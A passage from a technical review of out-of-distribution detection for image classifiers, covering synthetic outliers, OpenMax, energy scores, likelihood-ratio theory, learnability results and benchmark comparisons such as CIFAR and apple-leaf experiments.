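Image generators have improved since those experiments, and most recent work on synthetic images uses diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many small steps. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes Dream-OOD, a 2023 method that learns how the known classes are arranged in a diffusion model's text-based feature space, picks unlikely points in that space and turns them into realistic images. Training a classifier on these images can improve its detection of out-of-distribution inputs.

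Later methods choose the points more deliberately. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes the known features closest to a class boundary, pushes them just across it, and then generates images from them. Its reported average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 is about 30 percentage points lower than the best earlier method's. *GOOD* (2025) uses an existing classifier to steer the diffusion process itself towards images that are unlikely both as pixels and as features.

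Other researchers generate outliers directly as features rather than as images. In *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li and Zhang (2025) collect varied outliers by taking a chain of random steps through the feature space, using only the known data. Coverage remains a problem. *ARES* (2025) criticises earlier generators for producing outliers only within the region of the known data, and places its own over a wider range.

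None of this settles whether synthetic outliers work as well as real ones, since beating an earlier generator doesn't show that. Results also depend on which real outliers are used. Mohseni and colleagues got much worse results on CIFAR-10 when they replaced one real collection with another. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that images from the internet often include members of the known classes, and that removing them by hand is expensive. A generator could plausibly beat a badly chosen or badly cleaned collection, as the GAN beat images of house numbers. A fair test would train the same network once on real outliers and once on an equal number of synthetic ones, then test it on unknown classes from neither source.

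Methods that generate outliers with a general-purpose diffusion model also depend on real ones. The user doesn't have to collect them, because the model has already learned from a vast collection of real pictures, including many that would serve as outliers for a ten-class problem. *GOOD* acknowledges that the pre-trained model may limit how diverse the generated outliers are.

### Extra outputs computed after training

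An extra output can also be built from measurements of a trained classifier, without any outliers. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) introduced the best-known example, OpenMax, which treats an image's logits as a pattern. An image of a hammerhead shark should produce high logits for other sharks, fairly high ones for whales, and low ones for baseballs. An image that scores high for "hammerhead" without the rest of this pattern may be an outlier.

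OpenMax works as follows.

1. For each class, average the logits of all the training images that the network labels correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances.
3. For a new image, find the distance $d_k$ to the average of each of the few highest-scoring classes, and use the fitted distribution to convert it to a probability $q_k$ that the image is an outlier for that class.
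4. Take a share of each of those logits away and give it to a new "unknown" logit.

The last two steps use these formulas:

$$q_k = 1 - \exp\left[-\left(\frac{d_k - \tau_k}{\lambda_k}\right)^{\kappa_k}\right], \qquad z'_k = (1 - r_k q_k)\, z_k, \qquad z'_{K+1} = \sum_k r_k q_k z_k$$

The fit gives $\tau_k$, $\lambda_k$ and $\kappa_k$ for each class, and $q_k$ is zero when the distance is below $\tau_k$. The factor $r_k$ is 1 for the highest-scoring class and falls to zero for classes below the top few. Softmax over all K+1 adjusted logits then gives the final probabilities.

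The truck's logits differ from the cat's by four in every position. Softmax ignores this difference, but the distance between the two sets of logits is $4\sqrt{3}$, or about 6.9. Suppose this distance makes $q_k$ 0.9 for both cat and dog, and that $r_k$ is 1 for cat, 0.5 for dog and 0 for horse. The adjusted logits are then 0.2, 0.55 and 0, with 2.25 for "unknown", which gives the truck a 71% probability of being unknown.

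Bendale and Boult illustrate the method with fooling images, one of which the network classified as a baseball with near certainty. OpenMax reduced that probability to zero because the image's makers had raised the baseball score without reproducing the usual pattern in the other 999 logits. An attacker who knows about OpenMax could search for an image that reproduces the whole pattern, much as Borji included feature distance in an attack on another detector. Bendale and Boult argue that far fewer images would meet this requirement, but they left adversarial examples out of their experiments because the result would depend on which pairs of classes they chose. For example, a hammerhead image altered so that the network classifies it as a great white shark would probably pass, since the two classes have similar logit patterns.

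Unknown classes that resemble known ones cause the same difficulty even without an attacker. This may be why OpenMax improved only slightly over maximum softmax in the table of open-set results, and did slightly worse in two of the four rows.

Virtual-logit matching, which Haoqi Wang, Zhizhong Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for unfamiliar features instead of unfamiliar logits. The features of training images vary mostly along a limited number of directions. The method finds these main directions with principal component analysis, and splits each new feature vector into a part that lies along them and a remainder, $F^{\perp}(x)$. A large remainder means that the image has a combination of features that was rare in training. The length of the remainder becomes the extra logit, after scaling:

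$$z_{K+1}(x) = \alpha\, \lVert F^{\perp}(x) \rVert, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sum_i \max_k z_k(x_i)}{\sum_i \lVert F^{\perp}(x_i) \rVert}$$

where the sums run over training images. The detection score is the softmax probability of this extra output. Because the factor α makes the extra logit as large, on average, as the highest real logit on training images, the largest-output rule would reject many familiar inputs, and the method needs a threshold.

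Suppose α is 2 and the cat has a remainder of length 3. Its extra logit is 6, which gives the extra output a probability of 40%. If the truck's remainder has length 4, its extra logit is 8 and the probability is 99.6%. Low real logits and a long remainder are both signs of an unfamiliar input, and both raise the score.

Neither sign is guaranteed to detect inputs far from the data. As an input moves away along a ray, the remainder of a ReLU network's features (the part outside the main directions) grows in proportion to distance. The real logits do too, so the extra output ends up largest only if it grows fastest. A distant input whose features lie mostly along the main directions can still get a confident label.

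## What the extra output estimates

The detectors described so far differ in their losses, outputs and training outliers, and test results alone rarely show which difference matters. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke et al., 2022) works out what several of these methods would compute if trained perfectly. Some that look unrelated would compute the same thing, while uniform-output training, the closest alternative to the outlier class, would compute something slightly different.

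### The ideal classifier with K+1 outputs

Suppose a network has unlimited training data and can represent any function of its input. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the output probability minus the target, so the average slope over training examples with the same pixels x is zero when each output equals the share of those examples with its label. If 100 identical training images included 60 labelled "cat", 20 labelled "dog" and 20 labelled "outlier", the ideal outputs would be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

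Photographs hardly ever repeat exactly, but the argument also works with probabilities in place of counts. Let p(in | x) be the probability that a training example x came from the known classes rather than the training outliers, and let p(k | x, in) be the probability of class k if it did. The ideal outputs are

$$p_{K+1}(x) = 1 - p(\text{in} \mid x), \qquad p_k(x) = p(\text{in} \mid x)\; p(k \mid x, \text{in})$$

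In the example, p(in | x) is 0.8 and cats make up 0.75 of the known images, so the probability of "cat" is 0.6. The extra output therefore estimates the probability that an input came from the training outliers, which is narrower than the probability that the input is unfamiliar.

Bayes' rule splits the odds of the outlier class into two factors:

$$\frac{p(\text{out} \mid x)}{p(\text{in} \mid x)} = \frac{p(\text{out})}{p(\text{in})} \times \frac{p(x \mid \text{out})}{p(x \mid \text{in})}$$

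The first factor is the mixing ratio, so doubling the number of outliers doubles the outlier odds of every input. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how common x is among the training outliers relative to the known data. The truck in the first worked example had an outlier probability of 0.644, or odds of 1.81. If the network were ideal and had trained on equal numbers of outliers and animals, such an image would be 1.81 times as common among the outliers as among the animals.

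### Why the likelihood ratio is the best score

A detector can reject only a limited share of familiar inputs. Rejecting one kind of input counts toward this limit in proportion to how common the kind is among familiar inputs, and catches outliers in proportion to how common it is among outliers. The detector therefore catches the most outliers by rejecting the kinds with the highest likelihood ratio (outlier frequency divided by familiar frequency) first and stopping at the limit. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933). *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) points out that the likelihood ratio therefore also gives the highest possible AUROC.

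Two scores that rank inputs in the same order detect outliers equally well. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two scores have the same AUROC for every pair of distributions exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other, and that their FPR95s are then equal too. Since p(in | x) always falls as the likelihood ratio rises, thresholding p(in | x) is optimal at any mixing ratio, provided the outliers encountered in use have the same distribution as the training outliers.

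A network with a single output, trained only to separate known data from training outliers, would ideally estimate the same probability as the extra output. So in principle, class labels don't help detect outliers like those in training. Real networks do benefit from learning classification and outlier detection together, because the two tasks share features.

### Three scores from the same outputs

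Let m(x) be the largest of the class probabilities p(k | x, in), which is the confidence of an ideal classifier that takes for granted that the input belongs to a known class. Bitterwolf and colleagues compare three detection scores:

$$s_1 = p(\text{in} \mid x), \qquad s_2 = p(\text{in} \mid x)\, m(x), \qquad s_3 = p(\text{in} \mid x)\left(m(x) - \tfrac{1}{K}\right) + \tfrac{1}{K}$$

With an outlier class, $s_1$ is one minus the outlier probability. The score $s_2$, which Dhamija and colleagues used, is the highest probability among the known classes.

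Uniform-output training leads to $s_3$. Among the training examples at x, a share p(in | x) have ordinary labels and the rest have a target of 1/K for every class. The ideal output is again the average target, which for class k is

$$p(\text{in} \mid x)\, p(k \mid x, \text{in}) + \frac{1 - p(\text{in} \mid x)}{K}$$

The largest of these outputs is $s_3$.

The scores can disagree. The table compares two inputs to a classifier with ten classes.

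| Input | p(in \| x) | m | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.450 | 0.460 |
| B | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.437 | 0.491 |

Input A might be a scrawl halfway between a 3 and a 5, which is clearly a digit but could be either. Input B might be a vertical stroke that is slightly more common among the training letters than among the digits, but is almost certainly a 1 if it is a digit. A is the more familiar input by $s_1$ and $s_2$, but B is more familiar by $s_3$.

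The reversal comes from a bonus for outliers in $s_3$. Rearranging the formula gives $s_3 = s_2 + (1 - p(\text{in} \mid x))/K$, so the bonus is 0.01 for A and 0.054 for B. Uniform-output training in effect treats each outlier as having a correct label chosen at random from the K classes, so any answer has a 1/K chance of being right. The bonus can't exceed 1/K, so with 1,000 classes $s_2$ and $s_3$ differ by at most 0.001.

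Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a case in which the difference matters. A classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin has a national design, the other side is common to all countries, and half the photographs show the common side. The training outliers are poker chips. An ideal network with uniform-output training gives every country a probability of 1/K for a chip, because it was trained to, and also for a common side, because the photograph contains no evidence about the country. No threshold on $s_3$ can therefore separate chips from common sides. Any threshold that accepts 95% of coins must accept the common sides, and with them every chip, so the FPR95 is 100%.

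An outlier class avoids this problem. With 20 countries, $s_1$ is 1 for a common side and 0 for a chip, while $s_2$ is 0.05 for the common side and 0 for the chip. The extra output separates doubt about which class an input belongs to from doubt about whether it belongs to any class. A network with only K probabilities has to express both kinds of doubt in the same way.

### Which mistakes the score should prevent

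The likelihood ratio is optimal for separating outliers from familiar inputs, but many systems also need to avoid mislabelling the familiar inputs they accept. Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1, whether the input is a misread digit or an outlier with no right label, and any rejection has a loss of $c$. For an ideal network, $s_2$ is the probability that the top label is right. Accepting therefore has an expected loss of $1 - s_2$, and the system should accept when $s_2$ exceeds $1 - c$. This is Chow's reject option with every accepted outlier counted as a mistake.

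Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the rule for other costs. If misreading a known input costs 1, the best system accepts the inputs with the lowest values of

$$1 - m(x) + w\, \frac{p(\text{out} \mid x)}{p(\text{in} \mid x)}$$

where w is how much more it costs to accept an outlier than to reject one. The score is 0.50 + 0.11w for input A and 0.05 + 1.17w for input B, so A is the safer one to accept if w is above about 0.42. When w is very large, the likelihood ratio dominates and the ranking approaches that of $s_1$. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) arrives at a similar rule, which weighs the largest class probability against the ratio of the two densities.

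Because of this conflict, the usual measures can rank the same detectors differently. On synthetic data, Franc and colleagues compared a detector that used only the likelihood ratio with one that used only the classifier's risk of error. The likelihood-ratio detector had the higher AUROC (0.88 against 0.76), but the risk-of-error detector had the larger area under the open-set classification rate curve (0.86 against 0.82). *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) showed that out-of-distribution detection, selective prediction and choosing which examples to label next each have a different optimal score. A ranking of detectors on one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence of how they would rank on the others.

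The mixing ratio matters more for $s_2$ than for $s_1$. If a designer halved the number of training outliers, p(in | x) would rise from 0.90 to 0.95 for input A and from 0.46 to 0.63 for input B. A would still score higher on $s_1$, but their order on $s_2$ would reverse, with 0.47 for A and 0.60 for B. Moving the threshold can therefore undo the change for $s_1$ but not for $s_2$. Recalculating the probabilities for the new ratio would undo it for $s_2$.

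### Energy-based detectors

Energy-based detection, which Weitang Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, has no extra output. The energy of an input combines all K logits:

$$E(x) = -\ln\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

High logits give a low energy. The cat in the first worked example has an energy of −6.41. The truck's logits are each 4 lower than the cat's, so its energy is 4 higher, at −2.41. The energy therefore preserves the constant difference between their logits, which softmax discards.

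When outliers are available, training adds a penalty if a known input has an energy above a limit $m_{\text{in}}$ or an outlier has one below a higher limit $m_{\text{out}}$. Both penalties are squares of the excess or shortfall. Between the limits, the expected penalty at x is proportional to

$$p(\text{in} \mid x)\,(E - m_{\text{in}})^2 + \left(1 - p(\text{in} \mid x)\right)(m_{\text{out}} - E)^2$$

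Setting its slope to zero gives

$$E^*(x) = p(\text{in} \mid x)\, m_{\text{in}} + \left(1 - p(\text{in} \mid x)\right) m_{\text{out}}$$

With limits of −25 and −5, the ideal energy is −23 for input A and −14.2 for input B. The ideal energy falls linearly as p(in | x) rises, so it gives the same ranking of inputs as $s_1$. Training for low energy needn't interfere with classification, because Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the network can reach any energy by adding a constant to all its logits, which doesn't change the class probabilities.

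The earliest "none of the above" output, from 1990, has a constant logit α. Its outlier probability is $e^{\alpha}/(e^{\alpha} + e^{-E(x)})$, which depends on the input only through the energy $E(x)$ and rises with it. It therefore ranks the inputs to a given network in the same order as the energy score of 2020.

### Density as a comparison with noise

Unfamiliar inputs can also be detected by training a generative model on the known data and rejecting inputs with a low density p(x | in). Although the model trains only on known data, this method implicitly uses uniform noise as its outlier class. In uniform noise, every pixel takes any value with equal probability, so the density is the same everywhere and the likelihood ratio between noise and the known data is a constant divided by p(x | in). An ideal density model therefore ranks inputs exactly as an ideal discriminator between known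 data and noise does. According to *FLatS* (2023), many detectors based on distances between features also in effect estimate the density of the known data and treat outliers as uniformly spread.

Few real outliers look like uniform noise. Zhang and Wischik use this to explain why a density model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher densities to house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs, a result that had surprised many researchers. In their example, the known data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the outliers come from a much narrower one with the same mean, so the outliers lie where the known data are densest. If the outliers' standard deviation is 0.1, a perfect density model has an AUROC of only 0.06, while the likelihood ratio reaches 0.94 by rejecting values close to zero.

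In high-dimensional spaces, density can be high even where the training data contain no examples. For example, in a 1,000-dimensional normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 32 units away from it.

Zhang and Wischik suggest reading other detectors as likelihood ratios too, each with its own implied outliers. The table includes several of their cases.

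| Detection score | Outliers that the ideal score separates from the known data |
|---|---|
| Outlier probability, single in-or-out output, or energy trained with outliers | The training outliers |
| Density of the known data | Uniform noise |
| Density ratio using altered copies of the known images | Known images with random pixels changed |
| Density corrected for how well an image compresses | Images that compress to a small size |
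| Entropy of an ordinary classifier's probabilities | Known images, with ambiguous ones over-represented |

Entropy measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probabilities. With ten classes, the implied outlier distribution, relative to the known data, gives a completely ambiguous image ten times the weight of an unambiguous one. Nothing in that distribution resembles a truck, so if an entropy-based detector rejects trucks, it is because the classifier happens to be uncertain about them.

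### When the test outliers are different

For new outliers, the optimal score is the likelihood ratio between those outliers and the known data. An outlier class instead estimates the ratio between the training outliers and the known data, which can rank inputs very differently. Suppose a strange image has a density of $10^{-52}$ among the training outliers and $10^{-50}$ among the known data. With equal numbers of each in training, an ideal network gives the image a 99% probability of being known data, although it is extremely rare in both. That probability is correct, because the image is a hundred times more likely to have come from the known data than from the training outliers, but detecting new outliers requires a different comparison.

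If an image has zero probability under both distributions, the ratio is zero divided by zero and the ideal output is undefined. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend training outliers whose distribution covers every possible input. This defines the ideal output everywhere but doesn't make it useful, because even uniform noise meets the requirement. A broad collection of natural photographs better represents the outliers a photograph classifier will meet, even if it leaves much of pixel space uncovered.

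The class probabilities offer some protection because m(x) doesn't depend on the training outliers. If a zebra looks nothing like any training outlier, $s_1$ is high, but a classifier that splits its probability between horse and dog will still lower $s_2$. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used house numbers as the training outliers for CIFAR-10, $s_1$ separated new house numbers perfectly, but its average AUROC on seven other datasets was 0.84, against 0.90 for $s_2$. They recommend $s_2$ when the outliers are unknown. This works only to the extent that the classifier spreads its probability across classes on unfamiliar inputs. Fooling images exist because it often gives one class a high probability instead.

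Researchers who use likelihood ratios directly have the same difficulty. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which looks for unfamiliar objects in a scene pixel by pixel, notes that the true outlier distribution would have to represent every class missing from the training data. It uses a set of training outliers as a proxy. *FLatS*, which works on text, uses public corpora such as Wikipedia.

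### What the ideal leaves out

Two methods with the same ideal solution can behave very differently after training. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that networks may approach the ideal infinitely slowly and that each method has its own built-in tendencies. For example, density models and a discriminator trained against noise all separated CIFAR-10 from uniform noise perfectly, but on house numbers two density models had AUROCs of 0.07 and 0.21 and the discriminator had 0.71. The discriminator's loss fell almost to zero within a few epochs, which left little training signal for learning about other images.

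When the known data and the training outliers don't overlap, any function that equals 1 on the known data and 0 on the outliers minimises the loss, whatever it does elsewhere. The network's architecture and training procedure determine which of these functions it learns. Vernekar and colleagues' outlier class rejected distant points after training only on nearby ones. The ideal-classifier argument can't explain this result, because the ideal output at those distant points was undefined.

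A network may also be unable to represent the ideal, as Dhamija and colleagues' two-feature digit network probably was.

The argument applies least to adversarial examples, because the expected loss weights each input by how often it occurs, and these hardly ever occur by chance. A network can get extremely close to the lowest possible loss and still be wrong about all of them. Mohseni and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, rejected nearly all unaltered outliers but accepted nearly all altered ones.

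### When detection is learnable at all

The ideal classifier depends on the distribution of outliers, which is usually unknown in practice. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when a learner trained only on known data can still succeed, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory. The theory starts with a family of possible situations, each consisting of a known distribution, an outlier distribution and a proportion in which the two mix at test time. The classifier must give outliers the label K+1. Detection is learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the best achievable error as its training set grows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the family.

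If the family includes every possible situation, no algorithm can do this, because known data and outliers can overlap. Suppose half the known inputs and half the outliers are identical vertical strokes, and everything else is easy to tell apart. If outliers make up 10% of the test inputs, accepting the strokes gives an error of 5% and rejecting them gives 45%. If outliers make up 90%, accepting gives 45% and rejecting gives 5%. The training data contain no outliers, so they are the same in both cases and can't be used to determine which choice is better. Letters that look exactly like digits cause this problem in practice.

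Removing the overlap between known data and outliers isn't enough to make detection learnable. A thousand training digits could have come from countless known distributions, and an image outside the sample may belong to the known data in one and to the outliers in another. Fang and colleagues prove that a finite VC dimension, which limits how flexibly a set of classifiers can label data, doesn't guarantee learning here, although it normally does in ordinary classification. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Small colour images meet this condition because their pixels take whole-number values, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images of CIFAR size, so meeting it is of little practical help.

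These theorems assume a learner trained without outliers, but they also apply to an outlier class trained on a fixed collection of them. The collection counts as part of the algorithm because it doesn't depend on which outliers the system later receives. Training outliers help only to the extent that they are related to the later ones.

Detection can be learnable for narrower families of distributions. Fang and colleagues show that, if there are finitely many possible known distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each known distribution, one classifier can come arbitrarily close to the best error on both the known data and every outlier distribution that the family pairs with it. The overlapping strokes fail this condition because a classifier must accept them to do best on the known data and reject them to do best on the outliers. Detection is more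 promising for images whose labels and styles both differ clearly from those of the known classes. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed depend on the known distribution. They showed that separation without a minimum gap is still not enough, disproving a conjecture by Fang's group. But if every outlier is more than some distance τ from all the known data, a simple algorithm can accept only inputs within τ of a training example. It never accepts an outlier, and the share of known inputs it wrongly rejects shrinks towards zero as the training set grows.

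The number of examples can be enormous. If the known data fill a ball with a radius of 10τ in d dimensions, each example covers at most a $10^{-d}$ share of its volume, so covering half the ball takes at least $10^d/2$ examples. For the 384-pixel digits in Vasconcelos's thesis, that would be $5 \times 10^{383}$. Real digits occupy a tiny part of the pixel space, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties like this. The theory doesn't establish which of these properties a given application has.

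## The methods tested on the same data

An outlier class and uniform-output training would rank most inputs in nearly the same order if training were perfect, so only experiments can show which works better in practice. Two well-known papers report opposite results. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, reported that uniform-output training beat an outlier class. Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, reported that an outlier class did better, often by a wide margin.

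### Two designs and two verdicts

Hendrycks and colleagues train a finished classifier for a few more epochs on both known images and outliers. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, excluding images that also appear in the CIFAR sets. The outlier term has a weight of 0.5 in the loss, and the detection score is still the highest softmax probability. They chose the weight using noise and known images that they had jumbled, inverted or blended, rather than the test outliers.

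The FPR95 reported for Outlier Exposure reverses the usual definition. It is the share of known images that a detector wrongly rejects when its threshold catches 95% of outliers. Outlier Exposure lowered the average rate across eight kinds of outlier from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote only that the outlier class was "not as competitive", even with the same kind of training. They gave no figures and didn't name the detection score. In the same sentence, they made the same judgment about classifiers with a separate yes-or-no output for each class. Those classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.971 on CIFAR-10, against 0.978 for ordinary Outlier Exposure, so the gap for the outlier class may also have been tiny.

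Thulasidasan and colleagues trained an ordinary outlier class on 100,000 Tiny Images and used its probability as the score. They consider it an advantage over Outlier Exposure that their method has no loss weight, though the number of outliers in the mixture has much the same effect as one. The table compares their false-alarm rates with those of Outlier Exposure for the same type of network.

| Test outliers | CIFAR-10: Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-10: outlier class | CIFAR-100: Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-100: outlier class |
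|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 4.8% | 2.0% | 42.9% | 40.5% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 12.1% | 0.1% | 57.5% | 9.3% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 17.3% | 0.2% | 49.8% | 23.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.7% | 0.1% | 12.1% | 13.3% |

The comparison is less exact than the table suggests, because Thulasidasan and colleagues copied the Outlier Exposure figures from the 2018 paper. Those figures are for networks that were trained on outliers only in the last few epochs. When Hendrycks and colleagues included outliers from the start of training, the average false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 9.5% to 6.2%, but the 2021 comparison doesn't use that result. The two groups may also have used different methods to shrink the scene photographs, and the choice of method made a large difference in ATOM's results.

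In the 2021 comparison, Thulasidasan and colleagues also didn't test their outlier class on CIFAR-100 photographs. Outlier Exposure had its highest false-alarm rate for a CIFAR-10 network, 28.0%, on those photographs.

Their results on text were more mixed. Both groups used Wikipedia sentences as training outliers. For a newsgroup classifier, the outlier class had a lower false-alarm rate than Outlier Exposure on all five kinds of test text. For a classifier of short film-review sentences, its rate was 0.7% on full-length film reviews, against 32.6% for Outlier Exposure, but 70.9% on image captions, against 33.0%. It also did better on restaurant reviews and worse on sentences from a translation dataset. The classifier may have learned to assign long texts to the outlier class, which would help with reviews but not with captions. The comparisons are also flawed because the Outlier Exposure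 figures are for thresholds that catch 90% of outliers, although the 2021 table labels them as 95%.

### One network and one schedule

Bitterwolf and colleagues removed most of these differences. They used the same type of network for each method and trained it for 100 epochs with the same image augmentation, in batches of 128 known images and 256 outliers. The outliers came from OpenImages, a collection of nearly nine million photographs, which they shrank to CIFAR size. They avoided Tiny Images in the main experiment because its creators had withdrawn it over offensive pictures.

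They scored the outlier class with both $s_1$, one minus the outlier probability, and $s_2$, the highest probability among the known classes. Instead of following the common schedule, they trained the energy-based detector without outliers first and added them for the last ten epochs. The table gives FPR95, the share of outliers accepted when 95% of in-distribution inputs are accepted. The averages cover seven sets of outliers for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100.

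| Method | CIFAR-10: average | CIFAR-10: house numbers | CIFAR-10: CIFAR-100 photographs | CIFAR-100: average | CIFAR-100: house numbers | CIFAR-100: CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 53.0% | 47.9% | 60.4% | 67.6% | 75.5% | 80.6% |
| Energy with outliers | 18.6% | 10.4% | 65.6% | 35.9% | 39.5% | 92.8% |
| Outlier Exposure | 15.2% | 9.6% | 54.1% | 35.0% | 47.4% | 84.6% |
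| Outlier class, $s_1$ | 18.8% | 2.4% | 72.0% | 31.1% | 11.6% | 93.9% |
| Outlier class, $s_2$ | 16.5% | 7.5% | 55.2% | 33.3% | 37.1% | 84.5% |

Outlier Exposure had the lowest average on CIFAR-10, and the outlier class with $s_1$ had the lowest on CIFAR-100. Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the comparison in three more settings, two with Tiny Images as the outliers and one with ImageNet classes. Across all five settings, the averages were 19.5% for Outlier Exposure, 19.3% for the outlier class with $s_1$ and 19.6% with $s_2$. Accuracy on the known classes hardly differed either. The wide margins in the 2021 comparison therefore probably came from differences in training and test images rather than from the extra output.

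In a related experiment, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier together with an in-or-out detector that shared every layer but the last, and both became better at detecting outliers. The detector had an average FPR95 of 19.6%, compared with 23.5% for a network trained only to tell known images from outliers. Using the classifier's highest softmax probability as the detector gave an average of 29.3% instead of 53.0%, although the loss on its K outputs never included an outlier. On CIFAR-100, joint training barely improved detection by softmax probability.

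### What the averages hide

The CIFAR-10 average for Outlier Exposure combines results from seven tests. FPR95 was zero on scenes and two kinds of noise, 0.5% on faces and 9.6% on house numbers, but 42.3% on Tiny Images and 54.1% on CIFAR-100 photographs. The last two account for 91% of the sum of the seven rates. Adding a third kind of noise to the tests would lower the average without improving the detector.

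On the hardest test, telling CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 apart, training with outliers helped little or made results worse. A plain CIFAR-10 classifier accepted 60.4% of CIFAR-100 photographs. Outlier Exposure reduced this to 54.1% and the outlier class with $s_2$ to 55.2%, but the outlier class with $s_1$ accepted 72.0%. When the datasets were swapped, every outlier-trained method in the table did worse than the plain classifier. The outlier class with $s_1$ accepted 93.9% of CIFAR-10 photographs, hardly better than guessing. It still had the lowest average acceptance rate of the methods trained on CIFAR-100, but without the house-number images its average would be 35.0%, against 32.6% for Outlier Exposure.

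A likely cause is that the classifier learned to recognize outliers more by their style than by their subject. OpenImages includes many cats, dogs and cars, which are CIFAR-10 classes, yet the outlier class with $s_1$ accepted only 0.05% of new OpenImages photographs. The classifier must have relied on something other than the subject, perhaps the framing or the traces left by shrinking. Such cues don't help with CIFAR-100 photographs, because both CIFAR sets came from Tiny Images and have the same style. The $s_2$ score does better on them because it also falls when the classifier is uncertain between known classes.

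Hendrycks and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2018. Training with Outlier Exposure cut a scene classifier's false-alarm rate on images of house numbers from 19.9% to zero. On photographs of 69 kinds of scene outside the classifier's 365 classes, the rate barely changed, going from 87.3% to 87.5%.

### Apple leaves

A method's average score over unrelated datasets may be a poor guide to how well it does a particular job. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Devesh Shah, May 2026) compares the methods on 15,675 photographs of apple leaves taken in the field. The classifier has five classes, one for healthy leaves and four for diseases. Every method used a ResNet-18 network pretrained on ImageNet. The training outliers were 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because ImageNet classifiers mislabel them with high confidence.

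The table gives FPR95 on three sets of test outliers. "Separate outputs" means each class has its own yes-or-no output instead of the shared softmax.

| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Accuracy on leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 100% | 94.2% | 100% | 93.4% |
| Separate outputs, no outliers | 90.4% | 66.0% | 74.5% | 94.2% |
| Outlier Exposure | 55.1% | 27.6% | 84.7% | 93.6% |
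| Energy with outliers | 30.6% | 23.1% | 21.2% | 92.3% |
| Outlier class, separate outputs | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 94.4% |

The outlier class was almost perfect, but Shah excludes it from the ranking and treats it as an approximate upper bound. Shah's reason is that it requires someone to have collected and labelled outliers from the start. This isn't convincing, since Outlier Exposure and the energy method used the same 1,600 pictures and also needed them to be labelled as outliers.

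The differences in training are better reasons for caution. Only the outlier class started afresh from the general-purpose network. Outlier Exposure and the energy method adjusted the finished leaf classifier at a lower learning rate, which may have left them less able to learn new features. The outlier class also used separate outputs, which alone reduced FPR95 on flowers from 100% to 74.5%. A fairer test would start all the methods from the same weights and give Outlier Exposure a comparable amount of training. Shah tried to train Outlier Exposure without first tuning the classifier, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, but the training was unstable with only about 10,000 images.

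The test was also easier than real use in an orchard, where the difficult input would be a leaf with an unfamiliar disease. Photographs of apple leaves look much alike, and pictures of cars, fabrics and even flowers are obviously different from them. The original dataset includes rarer conditions and leaves with several diseases at once, which would have made a good test of unknown diseases, but Shah removed them to simplify the task.

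The study's AUROC for the softmax baseline on flowers also needs checking, because it is 0.415 in the results table and 0.58 in the later discussion. The two values add up to almost 1, as expected if the score had the wrong sign in one of the calculations.

### Detectors that measure distance

Shah also tried a nearest-neighbour score, which needs no outliers and no further training. It measures how far the direction of a new image's feature vector is from those of its five nearest neighbours among the training images. An image far from all five is probably unfamiliar. On flowers, this score had an AUROC of 0.81 with the ordinary leaf classifier, about the same as the 0.83 for Outlier Exposure with 1,600 outliers. The ordinary network had apparently learned features that separate leaves from flowers, but its softmax output didn't use them. After energy training with outliers, the nearest-neighbour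 score's AUROC rose to 0.98, above the energy score's 0.95.

The Mahalanobis detector summarises each class by an average instead of storing every training image. For class k, it measures

$$d_k(x)^2 = (F(x) - \mu_k)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (F(x) - \mu_k)$$

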